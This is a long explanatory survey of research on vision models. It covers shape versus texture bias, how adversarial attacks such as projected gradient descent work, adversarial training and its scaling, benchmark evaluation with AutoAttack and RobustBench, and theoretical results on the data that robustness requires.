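*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad check. It compared 52 models, trained on between 1 million and 1 billion pictures, with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, which included sketches, silhouettes, noise and the cue-conflict images. Vision transformers relied more on shape than most convolutional networks did, but no model relied on it as much as people. The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the 17 sets, and the largest gains came from bigger training sets, not from newer architectures. People had only a fifth of a second per picture and might have done better with more time.

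The same study measured whether models and people get the same pictures wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures. If they actually agree in this way on 93%, their error consistency is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.26, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On sketches, most models made much the same errors as one another, whatever their design, but different errors from people. CLIP and some networks trained on 940 million pictures made errors more like people's.

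*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that Google's ViT-22B reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time, when most models scored 20% to 30%.

Three image generators soon overtook ViT-22B, although all were smaller and had trained on less data. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, turned these programs, which draw pictures from text, into classifiers. For Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, they added random noise to a test picture and had the generator restore it once for each category, using a description such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer was the category whose restoration came closest to the original. Imagen scored 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, which computes how probable the picture is under each description, scored 92%.

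The table gives shape bias alongside average accuracy on the 17 altered sets, as Jaini and colleagues reported them.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, with noise added in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, with noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% |
| ViT-L, trained on the full ImageNet collection | 42% | 73% |
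| CLIP, 80 phrases per category | 57% | 71% |
| CLIP, one phrase per category | 80% | 55% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |

ViT-22B had twice the shape bias of ViT-L, but it also trained on nearly 300 times as many images, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of parameters and data. The two CLIP rows are harder to interpret because they describe the same network, and its score moved by 23 points when the researchers changed the number of phrases describing each category.

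Chat models that combine a vision network with a language model had a lower shape bias than ViT-22B. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues had such models pick one of 16 lettered options for each cue-conflict image. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision at 64%, while OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 48%. A larger language model made no consistent difference. The LLaVA-NeXT family scored 59%, 57% and 56% with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Changing the wording of the question had a larger effect, moving the shape bias between 49% and 72%. People also respond to instructions, though not completely. In a 2018 control experiment, ten people told to ignore shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

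Researchers have turned to other tasks for the chat models of 2025 and 2026. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) covers 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on silhouettes and on tasks about how people group separate elements into a whole. It scores likeness to people's answers separately from accuracy. The two scores can diverge, and likeness can also vary by task. Google's SigLIP, a small CLIP-style model, scored 0.75 for likeness on silhouettes but only 0.43 to 0.52 on the three other tasks. These results don't extend the shape-bias series, because a silhouette has no texture to compete with its outline.

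### Whether more shape bias brings more robustness

Geirhos and colleagues claimed in 2018 that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust, and they had some evidence. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures had an average error score of 69.3 across 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. Neither had trained on any of these corruptions. But the network trained only on repainted pictures, with a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network. It did better on noise and worse on most kinds of blur.

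One explanation is that variety in the training pictures improved robustness and the shape bias was a by-product. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and others in which training on repainted pictures seemed to improve robustness independently of shape bias.

The table above fits that reading. Adding noise in training raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 36 points and its accuracy on altered pictures by one point. Adding noise at test time as well raised the bias by another 21 points but lowered accuracy by 14. CLIP with one phrase was more shape-biased than CLIP with 80 phrases, but 16 points less accurate. Across all ten rows, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy is only about 0.13, although ten hand-picked classifiers, some of them variants of the same network, can't show whether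 the two are related in general.

Adversarial training shows most clearly that a high shape bias does not guarantee robustness. In the 2021 comparison, the more strongly a network had trained against attacks, the higher its shape bias, without exception. But stronger training also made the networks more vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%. Developers therefore cannot assume that raising a network's shape bias makes it safer to use.

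### Disputes over what the test measures

Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the cue-conflict images and the method of collecting people's responses. The texture cue in each image also includes colour and fragments of outline. The texture fills the background too, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for texture than for shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

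The original experiments included tests relevant to the last two objections. Geirhos and colleagues also tested images in which the texture appeared only inside the object's outline. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which supports the objection about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds further support, reporting that removing the background texture from the test images raised ordinary networks' scores by about as much as training on repainted pictures did. The objection about icons is weaker, because people kept choosing shapes even after the researchers told them to choose textures. However, they were presumably still clicking on the same silhouettes, so this result does not rule the objection out.

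Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a viewer loses when one kind of information is removed, rather than putting shape and texture in conflict. They showed 20 people and a range of networks 800 photographs from the 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each viewer kept.

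| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling leaves texture almost intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed accurate. But the standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mostly on local shape (the outlines of an object's parts) and have no built-in texture bias.

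Burgert and colleagues' own figures qualify that conclusion. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by 20%, so the network depended on texture much more than people did. Most of the 800 photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, as they acknowledge. Still, the experiment rules out the simple view that the network relies only on texture.

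Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), including two of the original experimenters, Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, helped to explain Imagen's striking shape bias score in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. Without retraining an ordinary CLIP-style model that had a shape bias of 60%, the team tested it on blurred pictures. Its shape bias rose with the amount of blur, and blur alone could account for Imagen's level. The right amount of blur also raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31.

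In a glance of a fifth of a second, human vision passes on mostly coarse detail, and Wolff and colleagues found that the most helpful blur for models came close to matching this. Part of the gap between people and models in 2018 may therefore reflect how much fine texture reached each of them, and not only how they used it. Shrinking the pictures can't fully explain the results for image generators, since Stable Diffusion and Parti received pictures 512 and 256 pixels across and still scored above 90% for shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also describes generative models as relying much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do, with large differences between kinds of object.

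Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticised both the images and the shape-bias formula. A keyboard covered in elephant skin may no longer be recognisable as a keyboard. When 88 people tried to name the cues, their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Convolutional networks free to use all 1,000 labels named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, so the shape bias compares two small numbers. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same 80% shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

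Kim and colleagues' replacement test contains 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, and each picture shows either a shape or a texture by itself. A network's score on each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so it gets 1/2 if that label comes second. Its average score is its sensitivity to that cue. By this measure the standard ResNet-50 was evenly balanced, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Adversarial training had seemed to increase shape bias, but the new test showed no such gain. Kim and colleagues also deliberately degraded networks by storing their parameters with fewer bits. On the old test, these networks looked more shape-biased even as their accuracy fell.

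The new test has weaknesses too. It uses ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as honeycomb, so an even score partly reflects the even choice of categories. It also measures only what a network can recognise, not which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict, because none of its images contain such a conflict.

### How much of the texture claim survives

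The standard networks of 2018 usually classified an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people classified it as a cat. None of the critics disputes those counts. But the broader reading, that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape, was overstated. It rested on images that favoured texture, and it does not fit the sharp drop in ResNet-50's accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the pieces of each image.

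Scale alone does not account for the shift from texture to shape. ViT-22B's shape bias of 87% is high, but much smaller models have matched or come near it. A ResNet-50 reached 81% by training on repainted pictures. Another rose from 34% to 90% with a training method modelled on how children's sight develops, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). Its accuracy suffered, although a more balanced version came close to people's shape bias with a modest loss of accuracy. GPT-4V, one of the most capable chat models of its day, scored 48%.

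The problem was therefore mainly one of measurement, but there was also a real difference between networks and people. On the test by Burgert and colleagues, which avoids the conflict images, the standard ResNet-50 was far more fragile than people, while CLIP scored within about three points of people on every alteration. Scale may have contributed to CLIP's result, since it trained on far more pictures. But the modern training method raised ResNet-50's score on the hardest alteration from 28% to 62%, about 70% of the way to the human figure, without changing its 25.6 million parameters.

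## Adversarial attacks on larger models and larger training sets

The shape and texture tests used the same pictures for every network, whereas an adversarial attacker tailors each change to one network. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against such changes, however accurate the network is on unaltered images. Progress since 2018 has come from training networks on attacked images, which has worked better with more parameters, images and computation. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to about 75%, still some 15 points below a rough estimate for people.

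### Following the gradient

The most common attack is projected gradient descent. The attacker has a copy of the network, an image x and its true label y, and wants a change δ that makes the loss L as high as possible. The attack starts from a small random δ and repeats one step:

δ ← proj(δ + α × sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient, which has one number for each colour value in the image. The sign of each number shows whether raising that colour value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only these signs, α is the step size, and proj moves any colour value that has gone outside the perturbation budget back to the edge of it.

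Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, and the attack has a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. If the random start puts the value at 125 and more red raises the loss, the first step takes it to 127. A second step in the same direction would take it to 129, so the projection cuts it back to 128, the highest value the budget allows. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient may have changed direction. If less red now raises the loss, the next step lowers the value to 126.

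The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step of the same kind. Many small steps make a stronger attack because the attacker recomputes the gradient as the image changes. Researchers usually take 10 steps when they train a network on attacked images and 20 to 100 when they test one.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its aim is to find the parameters θ that solve

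min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the network and S is the set of all changes within the budget. The inner part, the maximum, is the attacker's problem. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. In practice a program takes a batch of images, attacks each one for ten steps using the network's current parameters, and then nudges the parameters to lower the loss on the results. The attack has to start again for the next batch, because the network has changed.

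Adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Brian Bartoldson and three colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, counts computation in units of one forward pass, the computation needed to classify an image once. Ordinary training takes about three units per image, one to classify it and two to work out how to change the parameters. Adversarial training takes about 27 units, 20 for the ten attack steps and seven for the remaining work.

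Two networks with the same design on RobustBench show the benefit of adversarial training with extra data. The one with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The other, adversarially trained with 20 million extra computer-generated images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy.

Many recent networks are trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for answering differently on the attacked copy. The penalty is weighted by a number β. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues tested several values of β on one network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. As β rose from 2 to 6, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy on attacked images stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. A developer therefore cannot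 simply raise β to make a network more robust.

### Weak attacks and inflated scores

A tester has to find the same inner maximum, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, measured how often testers had failed to find it. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of the gradient attack, a third attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

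Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on defences that other researchers had published. In all but one of 49 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. It fell by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in eight. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 now have scores between 0% and 1.35% on RobustBench.

Some defences fail because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. If a network's output changes in jumps or depends on random numbers, a gradient attack gets poor directions, but the adversarial image still exists and another method may find it. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict their leaderboard to networks that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. They make exceptions for defences with a mathematical guarantee, and accept results from stronger attacks designed for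 a particular defence.

Those rules matter for new claims. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports robustness from a network that never trained on attacked images. Because the network starts from random internal states, it was tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. The paper acknowledges that its figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Given how the defences of 2019 and 2020 fared, the network's robustness remains uncertain until other groups have built attacks specifically for it.

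### The CIFAR-10 standings

The table shows how the best scores on RobustBench have risen. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a width multiplier.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
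| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks and their training sets grew together, so the table alone does not show which mattered more. Entries from a single 2020 project give a better comparison. Its WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them, a gain of 8.7 points. With the extra images, the WideResNet-70-16 scored 3.1 points higher than the much smaller WideResNet-28-10. The extra images probably helped so much because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

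*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) gave the best CIFAR-10 result as 75.28% robust accuracy with 93.6% clean accuracy. That entry adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, to the 2024 network in the last row. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench also lists a score of 73.10% under a stronger attack, which replaces MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71% and therefore ranks first. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network that fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under a stronger attack, just below the best entry without MeanSparse at 42.66%.

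The same thing had happened to a 2021 defence. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record until 2024, but its score fell to 64.20% when attackers prepared images against the network it was built from.

The leaderboard has aged as well. Its newest network dates from 2024, as Bunzel notes, and at least one later result is higher than its top entry. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy, using a vision transformer instead of a WideResNet. They also varied size and training time separately:

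| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A larger network added 0.9 points, and three times as much training added 1.2. Combining a larger network with five times as much training added 3.7. The leaderboard does not yet list a stronger attack designed for this network, so its score is based on AutoAttack alone.

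### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones but not with an ordinary network. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 robust networks. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary network scores 99.5% and the robust MeanSparse entry scores 93.6%, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes.

Robust networks lose more clean accuracy on harder datasets. For ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Bunzel lists a top entry with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary network reaches 91.0% clean accuracy. That top entry is also a MeanSparse network evaluated only with AutoAttack. Stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse networks by 2 to 3 points on the CIFAR leaderboards, so 62.12% may be too high by a similar amount.

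Part of the gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs and far more training data. Between robust and ordinary networks of exactly the same design, the average gap is 4 to 14 points, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. Bunzel found a published score for the exact design for only 90 of the 186 networks, but the direction of the gap is consistent. Some theorists think the trade-off is unavoidable, but the ImageNet results below suggest that scale can shrink it.

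### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

To estimate how far the approach behind the rise from 44% to 74% can go, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the loss falls as adversarial training gets bigger. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from generative models trained to imitate CIFAR-10, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted and control their quality.

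They measured quality by FID, a score for how far the statistics of a generated set are from those of real images. Zero means no measurable difference, and their generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants that the fit determines. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither changes E, the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. In the full version B and E depend on image quality, so better images lower the floor itself.

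Bartoldson and colleagues' fit puts E, the floor on the loss, at 0.48 with perfect images and 0.56 with images from one of their best generators, which has an FID of 1.76. At 10^25 arithmetic operations, thousands of times more than they used for their best network, the predicted losses are 0.53 and 0.61, close to those floors. Two other fitting methods gave similar results. They converted the losses into accuracies and concluded that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%.

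The formula also shows how to divide computation between parameters and training images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, and with high-quality images, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. With more computation and 500 million training images, counting repeats, they reached 73.71%, the highest score on the leaderboard.

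The researchers estimated that a network would need about 10^30 operations to match people, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times as many operations as their best run, which took a little over 10^21. If parameters and images were equal in number, 10^30 operations would correspond to about 11 trillion of each. They concluded that progress depends on better algorithms and designs, because scaling up the existing ones is impractical.

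The formula worked well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the results for two generators left out of the fit, and the settings chosen with it produced a record. But the estimate of 10^30 is nearly nine powers of ten beyond the largest run, so small errors in α or β would change it greatly. The formula also describes only one type of network trained in one way. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues learned from about as many images, assuming the usual 50,000 per pass, and scored 1.3 points higher. A different design can therefore shift the curve, though this one shifted it only slightly.

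The plateau is therefore better evidence about adversarial training as researchers practised it in 2024 than about what is possible. It still fits the critics' view that size alone would not be enough, and it is more precise than anything they wrote because it separates the part of the loss that scale removes from the part that remains.

### Attacked images that mislead people

To study the errors that remain when accuracy plateaus below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people labelled the attacked images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

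The human labellers did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Some attacks had hidden the object so that nobody could tell what it was. Others had drawn a different object, so that a picture labelled "horse" looked to most labellers like something else. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, and for 39% of those, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

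The people's accuracy over all 10,000 images comes to 90.46%, assuming they would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. The researchers did not test this assumption. On the other 2,629 images, which were the difficult ones, the people averaged about 64%.

The labellers' 90.46% accuracy is close to the plateau in the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each number as support for the other. The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because all three labellers were members of the research team. More importantly, the attack searched for images that would fool the network, not the labellers. An attacker who could compute gradients for a human brain would surely find images that fooled people more often, so the 90% doesn't measure people's robust accuracy in the way that 73.71% measures the network's.

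Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. Both rise by about six points, so the gap stays at about 17. Invalid images therefore make a perfect score unattainable on this test, but they don't account for the network's lower score. In roughly 1,600 cases out of 10,000, the average person recognised the object and the network did not.

GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, 20 points below the human score. The images were not designed to fool GPT-4, so this tests how well an attack on one network carries over to a commercial model that handles both images and text. Some of the gap may come from the tiny size of the images, because GPT-4 did not label the originals.

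Bartoldson and colleagues recount earlier experiments showing that adversarial images can mislead people too. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed that attacks on ordinary networks could mislead people who saw the images only briefly, though people generally got them right with enough time. In 2023 Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks instead, and the resulting images misled people who had extra time to look. Attacks on these more robust networks tend to change what the picture shows, while attacks on ordinary networks usually look like faint noise.

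This is a sign of progress, since it means robust networks depend more on the features people use. It also creates a new risk. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that anyone with a robust network could use a simple attack to make images that fool people.

### A billion images on ImageNet

Until 2024, almost nobody had tried adversarial training with web-scale data. The largest adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters, and the usual training data was the standard ImageNet set of 1.28 million photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled it up to a billion parameters and about a billion images.

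They made this practical by splitting the training into two stages. The long first stage used shrunken images and a weak attack of one or two steps, and the short second stage used full-size images and a three-step attack. Web images have captions instead of labels, so they used the text encoder from a CLIP-style model to turn the captions into training targets. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

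Their experiments vary the size of the network, the training set and the amount of training one at a time, which few studies of scale do. The robust accuracies in this table come from a 20-step gradient attack at 4/255, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Network | Different training images | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.28 million | 0.3 billion | 73.0% | 52.5% |
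| ViT-L | 1.28 million | 0.3 billion | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.28 million | 0.3 billion | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | About 13 million | 0.3 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | About 13 million | 0.8 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | About 13 million | 0.8 billion | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | About 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | About 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

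Enlarging only the training set, from the 1.28 million images of standard ImageNet to 13 million, raised the robust accuracy of ViT-L by 1.4 points. Training for longer on the larger set added another 2.2 points. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points on the smaller set and 2.2 points on the larger one. Researchers who enlarged only the network on standard ImageNet would therefore have concluded that size had stopped helping.

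The largest network, with about a billion parameters, scored 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. The previous best had scored 59.6% and 78.9%. The attack made the largest network misclassify 15% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 24% for the previous best. The largest network took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best. It does not appear in the standings that Bunzel used, where the ImageNet leader has 62.12%.

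This result differs from the plateau on CIFAR-10, where far more computation than before had added only three points. One likely reason is that the two datasets were at different stages. CIFAR-10 researchers had been adding tens of millions of images to their training sets for years, while 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison had no extra data. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in the range they tested, but they did not fit a curve, so their results do not show where ImageNet would level off. The 71% is also for a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the limit used on CIFAR-10.

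Scale also improved clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the billion-parameter network is about 7 points behind the best ordinary network, while the leaderboard's top entry is 12 points behind. These results are the strongest evidence so far that more data and larger networks reduce brittleness under attack, as long as training includes attacks.

### Attacks outside the training budget

A network learns to resist the attacks it trains on, but an attacker can use others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports that networks trained on attacks that limit the change to each colour value did badly against other kinds of change. Networks trained on attacks that limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) did better. Training on both kinds of attack added little.

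Scale also seems to have helped against attacks that a network had not trained on. The billion-parameter network of Wang and colleagues trained only against attacks that limited the change to each colour value. Against attacks that limited the overall size of the change, it scored 70.4%, about 14 points above the previous best among networks trained the same way. Against attacks that limited the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily, it scored 46.7%. This was about 13 points above the previous best, but well below the 71.0% it scored against the type of attack it had trained on.

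Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on changes that no attacker chose. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unusually bad case, and adversarial training does improve accuracy averaged over many kinds of corruption. But a developer who picks a network for its place on the leaderboard may get one that performs worse in bad weather.

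### Visible changes and CLIP-style models

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, most of which had no adversarial training, so their comparison is closer to the original question of whether ordinary scaling cures brittleness. They used six kinds of altered ImageNet pictures: random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness; two types of overlaid geometric pattern; objects added from other photographs; corruptions such as fog; and paintings and other renditions. The attack success rate is the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

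They fitted a straight line to the success rate and the logarithm of the number of training images x:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(x)

For the smallest training set, 1.2 million images, the logarithm is 6.08 and the line gives a success rate of 55.53 − 19.2 = 36%. For the largest, 22 billion images, the logarithm is 10.34 and the line gives 23%. A training set more than 18,000 times as large is associated with a success rate about 13 points lower. If the trend continued, the success rate would reach 10% at about 250 trillion images.

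Since larger training sets usually went with larger networks, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted a second formula with both quantities:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

Here a tenfold increase in images lowers the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, and going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers it by about 2 points. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 12.53 points. Taken literally, these figures mean that almost all of the apparent benefit of more data came from the networks being bigger.

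That reading goes further than the evidence allows, because two numbers cannot capture other differences between the models, such as design and image quality. The second formula predicts a rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G, a network of 1.14 billion parameters trained on 142 million carefully selected images, but its actual rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all. SwinV2-L, trained on only 14 million images, had a rate of 16.8%, better than the first line predicts for 22 billion. Zimmerli and colleagues also point out that, in practice, a developer cannot train a huge network well on a small dataset.

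These visible changes have no perturbation budget and don't depend on the network under test, so the results measure something closer to average-case failure. A model with a 10% success rate in this study could still score 0% against a gradient attack. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient attacks to future work.

The CLIP-style models in the study did worse than the data line predicts for training sets of 400 million to 5 billion pairs. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the low quality of web captions and pictures is the reason, but they did not test this. For a given CLIP-style design, more training pairs almost always lowered the attack success rate.

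CLIP can also be attacked without any computation. Because it learned from pictures and text together, it responds to words written inside a picture. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Web pictures often contain the name of what they show, on packaging or a shop sign, so reading the words is a useful shortcut during training. More web pictures would probably not discourage this, because the shortcut would work on them too, as in Geirhos and colleagues' example of the stars and moons.

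Zimmerli and colleagues also gave six people and five models photographs from ten easy classes, covered with a geometric pattern at several strengths. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength. At the greatest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people identified correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 already did poorly at the weakest strength. After three passes of retraining on ImageNet with the pattern over half the pictures, the same network came close to human accuracy, with no added parameters or new photographs. Its resistance carried over to patterns with new shapes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours.

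## Theoretical results on whether scale can give robustness

Experiments can only test networks that somebody has trained, so the plateau in the CIFAR-10 scaling law may reflect the methods of 2024 rather than a lasting limit. A theorem can cover every possible network, including ones far too large to build, but only for data that meet its assumptions. Since 2018, theorists have proved that in simplified settings robust classification can require many more examples and parameters than ordinary classification. These proofs do not guarantee that a developer who uses that much data and that many parameters will get a robust image classifier.

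### The number of examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. The examples of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ:

x = y × θ + noise, where y is +1 or −1

A typical number in θ has size about 1. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The two classes overlap heavily in any single number, but a classifier that adds up the evidence from all d numbers can tell them apart.

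One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses that example as its estimate of θ and checks whether a new example points the same way. But Schmidt and colleagues proved that if an attacker may shift every number by up to ε, learning needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples, and that about ε²√d are enough. With fewer than the minimum, the error under attack is close to 50%, the same as guessing, for any learning algorithm and any size of network.

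For example, suppose that each example has 3,072 numbers, like a CIFAR-10 image, that each number in θ is +1 or −1, and that σ is 4. The classifier built from one example gets more than 99.9% of new examples right. An attacker who shifts each number by 0.5, an eighth of σ, makes it wrong on about 98% of them. A classifier built from the average of ten examples is wrong on about 0.2% under the same attack.

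The proof relies on the fact that a learner can know little about θ from a few noisy examples, so its best estimate of each number in θ is close to zero. If every entry in that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. Anyone who has only those training examples then cannot tell the two classes apart.

The result depends on the kind of noise in the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which every number is +1 or −1. A classifier can round each number to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a robust network needed. On CIFAR-10, rounding made no significant difference.

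Experiments on photographs fit the theory. An adversarially trained network correctly classified all of CIFAR-10's attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, robust accuracy kept improving with more training images after ordinary accuracy had stopped. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might simply be too small to train a robust network of the usual design. Extra images later raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 by 8.7 points, which supports their suggestion.

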